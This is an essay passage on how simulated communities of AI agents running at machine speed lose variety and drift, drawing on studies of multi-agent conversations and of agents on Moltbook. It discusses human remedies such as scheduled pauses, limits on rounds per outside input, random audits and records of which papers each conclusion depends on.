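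"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these results. Most of the settling happened early, and one measure of variety fell by only about 3 percent between the first third of the conversations and the last. Agents with no topic also have nothing to direct their conversation, whereas philosophers discussing free will are supposed to stay near the subject. OpenAI's agents kept making progress for 88 hours, though they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Kong and colleagues' results are most worrying for discussions of trade-offs, where members have no such aids.

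The writing of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna also moved towards collectivism over 200 rounds, while that of GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualism. Nobody had asked the models to discuss either. In a community of political philosophers, a reader might easily mistake such a drift for the result of the debate.

People can apparently counteract some of the narrowing. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that human users configure and steer. The typical agent's posts became less varied over its first weeks, but about 13 percent of agents ranked in the top fifth both for the variety of their own posts and for how much they differed from other agents.

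Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed another 53. How often people intervened made little difference to how varied their agents were. Users of the more varied agents were more likely to have changed their agent's settings, tools or sources of information, and less likely to have adjusted its stored memories. One user, whose agent had read widely, said he had given it "a library card". Another had given theirs material on theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and advised others to "feed it something that is not about AI".

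These are associations in a small, self-selected group, and some agents may have stayed varied because they ran on different models. Variety also doesn't guarantee truth, as the invented religion suggests. But the study gives designers some reason to care more about what they feed a community than how often. At a speed-up of 1,000, a simulated week lasts ten minutes, so someone who wanted to adjust an agent once every simulated week would have to do it about 140 times per real day.

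### From seeding to tests

In a community seeded with persona prompts, members will still sign their papers as Kantians after a thousand rounds, but the scholar personas suggest that this may do little to keep the discussion wide. Differences between models last longer. After 1,000 rounds, a simple program could usually still tell which of the five models had written a passage. A human community also keeps gaining new differences from students who grew up in different places, and a closed simulation has no equivalent source.

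Separating schools still works if they meet after a fixed number of rounds. If they meet once a week in real time, 19 simulated years pass between meetings. But separation mostly preserves existing differences. Kong and colleagues' separate groups of the same model didn't end up far apart, whereas human schools diverge partly because different things happen to them.

Critics gain the most from speed. Suppose each attack on the definition of knowledge has one chance in 10,000 of finding the ten-coins case. The chance of finding it is 63 percent after 10,000 attacks and more than 99 percent after 50,000. If every critic has the same blind spot, so that the chance is zero, speed doesn't help. It also helps little with a trade-off when everyone has already heard the arguments.

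Review catches invalid steps about as well at high speed, and simulated reviewers can keep up with simulated authors. For less definite mistakes, review may continue without catching them. Even a mild bias among reviewers can remove most dissent in ten rounds if authors imitate what they read. At two rounds per simulated year, the simulation completes ten rounds in less than two days. A human journal would take five years at the same rate, and in that time readers could complain and editors might retire.

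Replacing members with copies whose memories are blank can continue at machine speed, but it also stops preserving disagreement. A thirty-year generation lasts 11 days, so a drift back to the shared prior that would take humans centuries could be nearly complete within four months. Replacing members with differently trained models almost stops. If developers release a suitable model every three months, the community waits 250 simulated years for each one.

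At machine speed, a simulated community can still test claims by proof at full speed, but it can no longer test them by experiment or forecast. Designers can reuse old questions, but a community that takes the same exam every simulated year will take it 1,000 times in a real year. If the designers select or retrain members by their scores, the community will gradually learn to do well on that particular exam.

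### Letting the world catch up

The simplest remedy is to schedule pauses. A community that runs for one day and then stops for thirty still has an average speed-up of about 32, but the pause gives people time to read some papers, put objections to the members and survey human philosophers about new cases. A month is too short for most experiments, and far too short to see how children turn out.

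A designer could instead limit how many rounds the community may hold per useful outside input. Suppose the limit is 20 rounds, and the members normally hold two per simulated year. With a useful input every week, they can hold 1,040 rounds in a calendar year, which is a speed-up of 520. With one a month, the speed-up falls to 120. The rule depends on how "useful" is defined, since a loose definition would include the unrelated passages in Kong and colleagues' experiment. The designer could check whether papers written ten rounds later still use the input.

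Lai and colleagues suggest showing users when an agent's output is becoming repetitive and inviting them to add sources from outside its current topic. A simulated community could pause automatically when its papers became too similar. But its members might be converging because one of them had found a good argument, so a person would have to look at the papers before deciding whether to add outside sources.

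Human readers can also audit a random sample. If 1 percent of papers contain a serious mistake that the auditor would recognize, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such paper, whether the community has written ten thousand papers or ten million. At ten papers a day, the audit takes a month. The community should pause during that month, because otherwise it will advance 82 simulated years before the results arrive.

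Auditors can't catch a mistake that they share with the authors, and they may reject good work because it seems strange. A podcast summary from Forethought warns that selecting against moral reasoning that humans find "weird" could lock in something mediocre. Auditors should therefore have to name the faulty step or premise before they reject a paper.

Random sampling may also miss the few papers that matter most. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of the project at first, and succeeded only after they started using a shared graph showing which theorems depended on which. A philosophical community could keep a similar record of the premises and papers behind each conclusion. If its answer about free will depended on only a dozen papers, a person could read them in a day or two, even if the community had written thousands.
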